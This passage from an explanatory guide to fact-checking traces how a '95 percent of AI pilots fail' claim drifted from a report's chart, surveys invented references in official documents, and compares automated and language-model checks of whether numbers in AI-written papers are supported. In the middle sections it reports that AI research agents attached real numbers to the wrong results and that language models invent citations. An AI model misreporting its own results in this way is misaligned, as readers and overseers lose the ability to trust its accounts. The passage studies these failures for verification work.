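| Shibu, August 20 | Nearly 95% saw zero return | Companies with in-house AI |

Estrada's headline is fairly close to a sentence on page 3 of the report. A checker who stopped after finding the number in the report's first paragraph would have approved the claim. The claim changed most within the report, between the chart and the summary, so the chart is the place to look for evidence.

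### What the chart measured

The chart gives the share of organisations that reached each stage with two kinds of AI.

| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools made for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Twenty percent of organisations piloted a specialised tool, and a quarter of those succeeded (5/20), as Wiblin points out. The rest had no pilot that could fail. Challapally and colleagues divided successes by pilots for general chatbots, reporting that about 83 percent of pilots led to implementation, but divided by all organisations for specialised tools. This makes the gap between the two kinds of tool look much wider than it is.

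The chart also counts organisations, not pilots. A company that ran ten pilots and kept one tool would count as one success, so the chart cannot provide a failure rate for pilots.

The chart also doesn't support "zero return". According to a note on page 7, a specialised tool succeeded if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool with a small positive return would therefore fall outside the 5 percent. The appendix defines success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and says that the team measured returns six months after each pilot. The research ended in June 2025, so the team could not have done this for any pilot that finished in 2025. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that six months may be too short to capture all the successes.

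The numbers seem to come from the 52 interviews, in which case 5 percent is two or three organisations. If three organisations in a random sample of 52 had succeeded, the true share could plausibly be from 1 to 16 percent. The 25 percent is even less certain, because it would mean about three successes among ten organisations, which gives a plausible range of 7 to 65 percent. These ranges are too narrow, since the sample was not random and included only organisations willing to discuss their AI projects.

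A writer who now cites 25 percent as the true success rate would therefore start a new citation chain from the same few companies. Wiblin already changes the figure's meaning slightly in his critique, at one point describing a quarter of custom AI applications as rapidly turning a profit. The chart counts organisations, and a tool could qualify by improving productivity alone.

Another result in the report has the same weakness. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, against 33 percent for tools built internally. If these are success rates, they are hard to reconcile with a 95 percent failure rate, because the overall success rate would have to lie between 33 and 67 percent. But a table on the same page labels almost the same numbers as shares of all deployments, in which case they would not be success rates.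 Estrada wrote that internal projects succeed "only one-third as often", although 33 percent is about half of 67.

### One root source and a corrected sentence

All the articles above depend on one report, so they count as one source. Two of its four authors worked at MIT, which explains the label "MIT study". But the notes on page 2 describe the findings as preliminary, and MIT's head of media relations later called the report unpublished work that had not been peer-reviewed.

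Wiblin found that all four authors work on AI agents or on systems that connect them, so they also had an interest in the answer. They conclude that companies' AI tools fail mainly because the tools do not learn or remember. They recommend agents that do, and name NANDA among the systems that will make this possible. People developing a replacement have a reason to exaggerate how badly current products perform, just as the drone founder had a reason to exaggerate what a technology could do. The four have not published their interview data, so nobody else can check the results.

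Later research partly supports this pessimistic claim. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, reviewed the evidence for a Senate committee and found large gains on single tasks but weaker effects on whole companies. For example, an AI assistant helped 5,179 customer support agents resolve 14 percent more issues an hour on average. So it is quite possible that most companies had no measurable profit from AI by mid-2025. But results like this measure how fast people work, not how many pilots fail, so they can't be used to calculate a better failure rate.

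Rinehart also describes how slowly companies adopted electricity. American factories began to switch in the 1890s, but electricity overtook steam only around 1920, because the largest gains came after companies reorganised production. A company that sees no return six months after a pilot may be early rather than unsuccessful. The testimony is itself a hearing document, so anyone using one of its figures should open the study it cites.

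A sentence that the report can support would be:

> In a small, non-random sample of organisations studied in early 2025, about 20 percent had piloted a specialised generative AI tool, and about 5 percent said one had markedly improved productivity or profit.

This report does not include the share of AI pilots that fail, so a writer who needs that number would have to look elsewhere or leave it out.

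### References that do not exist

Sometimes a checker finds that a cited source does not exist. This differs from a dead-end citation, where the document is real but irrelevant. An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the source before publication, but the claim attached to it may still be true, and other sources may support it.

Rachel George, who teaches international relations at Stanford, collected three official cases in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, an article for the website Tech Policy Press. Two of them, South Africa's draft AI policy and the EU cybersecurity report, appeared earlier as examples.

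| Document | What people found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Threat report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 26 incorrect footnotes of 492, by one count | The agency corrected some links in a revised version |
| South Africa's draft national AI policy | At least six invented citations of 67 | The government withdrew the draft |
| US "Make Our Children Healthy Again" assessment | Some studies did not exist, and the report misattributed others | |

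George introduces all three documents as built partly on research that did not exist, but the details do not quite support that for ENISA. An "incorrect" footnote could be a broken link to a real page, so 26 is not a reliable count of invented sources. The *Washington Post* found that dozens of footnotes in the American assessment contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in text. The marker is strong evidence that someone used the software to produce those footnotes, but some of the studies they cite may be real.

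To test a reference, a checker can search for its exact title, follow its DOI, and look at the contents page of the journal issue. A DOI that leads to a different article is as bad a sign as one that leads nowhere. Finding one invented reference is a reason to test all the others, because the same careless process probably produced them.

Checking that each source exists becomes less useful as language models invent fewer sources. George describes a 2023 study in which 55 percent of GPT-3.5's citations were invented and 43 percent of the real ones had substantive errors. For GPT-4, a later model, the figures were 18 and 24 percent. In total, about 74 percent of GPT-3.5's citations and 38 percent of GPT-4's were faulty. The check would have caught about three quarters of GPT-3.5's faulty citations but fewer than half of GPT-4's. Both models are now very old, and tools that search for sources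 before writing tend to invent fewer, but they can still misreport the contents of a real document.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), an October study of research papers written by AI agents, found that misreported numbers were much more common than missing ones. The agents had run computer experiments in physics, chemistry and related fields and written up the results. Their files were public, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues could compare numbers in the papers with the experiment records.

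They examined 211 reported results from 17 papers and found no proper support for 53. Only 6 of the 53 were missing from the files. The other 47 were in the files, but an agent had attached them to the wrong thing. For instance, one agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another credited its own method with a score that belonged to the method it was trying to beat. A third reported that a technique multiplied a cost by 1.57, when the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

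The sample included extra numbers that the team's own software had approved. After correcting for this, the team estimates that about 81 percent of unsupported numbers were misattributed. The 6 missing numbers were not necessarily invented either, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it.

The 95 percent claim has the same fault. The 5 percent in the chart describes organisations with a successful specialised tool, but the summary applies it to pilots. A checker who only searched the report for the number would have found it and could have missed the mismatch.

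### How well software judges support

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested three automated ways to check a number. The simplest looks for the number anywhere in the files. A stricter program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label it in the files, using this score:

score = shared words / √(distinct words in both texts together × words in the paper's text)

If the paper's text has eight relevant words, the label has five, and three are in both, there are ten distinct words. The score is 3/√(10 × 8), or about 0.34, well above the program's minimum of 0.12. To guard against coincidence, the program repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, it tries values from 0.4573 to 0.4593 and accepts 0.4583 only if it scores higher than all ten.

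The last method used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with the passage from the paper and the three best matches from the files as input. The table shows how each method did on the 158 supported and 53 unsupported numbers. The last two columns give likelihood ratios, which are the method's acceptance and rejection rates for supported numbers divided by the same rates for unsupported numbers.

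| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted | Ratio for an acceptance | Ratio for a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere | 100% | 94% | 1.06 | 0 (only three rejections) |
| Number and surrounding words match | 49% | 13% | 3.7 | 0.58 |
| Language model | 95% | 36% | 2.6 | 0.08 |

Finding the number somewhere in the files is almost no evidence that it has proper support. If a reader starts with a 75 percent probability that a number is properly supported, acceptance by the language model raises it to 89 percent, and rejection lowers it to about 19 percent. Acceptance by the word-matching program raises it to 92 percent, but rejection lowers it only to 64 percent, so most of the numbers that program rejects would still have proper support. These percentages are approximate because the sample contains extra approved numbers.

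The methods also work well together. Among 129 numbers not used to tune any method, the program and the language model both accepted 52, and 51 of those had proper support.

In all 19 cases where the language model wrongly accepted a number, the number was a real value from the wrong place. The model evidently treats a number as supported if it appears in the files under a plausible label, as a hurried person does. The word-matching program more often rejected good numbers, for example when a sentence contained several results or when a neighbouring value had almost the same label.

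The language model answered once for each number and could not open the files, so a model with more time and full access might do better. The human labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers separately labelled 48 numbers and agreed in 47 cases on whether the number had support. But when one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers, that judgement changed for three.

Matching verdicts from several runs of the same model are closer to one source than to several, so they are a poor substitute for a second opinion. In the benchmark the papers came from, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged each paper four times and gave the same verdict every time on about 90 percent of the criteria. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers with the same instructions. It passed 12 of them on research integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, and the two models agreed on 22 of the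 30.

### Dividing the work

Software can already do most of the searching. It can check whether each reference exists, collect the cited pages, compare the wording at each link, and flag a dropped hedge or a changed number. It can also look for shared mistakes, such as Estrada's 150 interviews, across far more articles than a person could read. George suggests that governments require references to be audited before publishing commissioned research, much as they audit budgets. Such an audit would probably have caught the invented citations in South Africa's draft policy.

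It would not have caught the 95 percent claim, because the report exists and page 3 contains a sentence very close to the headline. A program that compared the two would probably have accepted the claim. To find the error, a reader has to compare page 3 with the chart on page 6 and ask what the percentages are shares of. A capable language model can make that comparison if asked, but it cannot examine unpublished interviews.

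The accuracy figures above also come from an unusually easy setting, in which every number had a complete set of files behind it. Policy papers seldom include their data, and they often make claims about causes or the future, which matching numbers does little to check. A person still has to decide whether two experts reached a forecast separately, whether a definition of success suits the decision, and how much weight to give a source with something to sell. For the few claims that a decision depends on, whoever signs the document should open the root source too, because colleagues who ask where the number came from will expect them to know.
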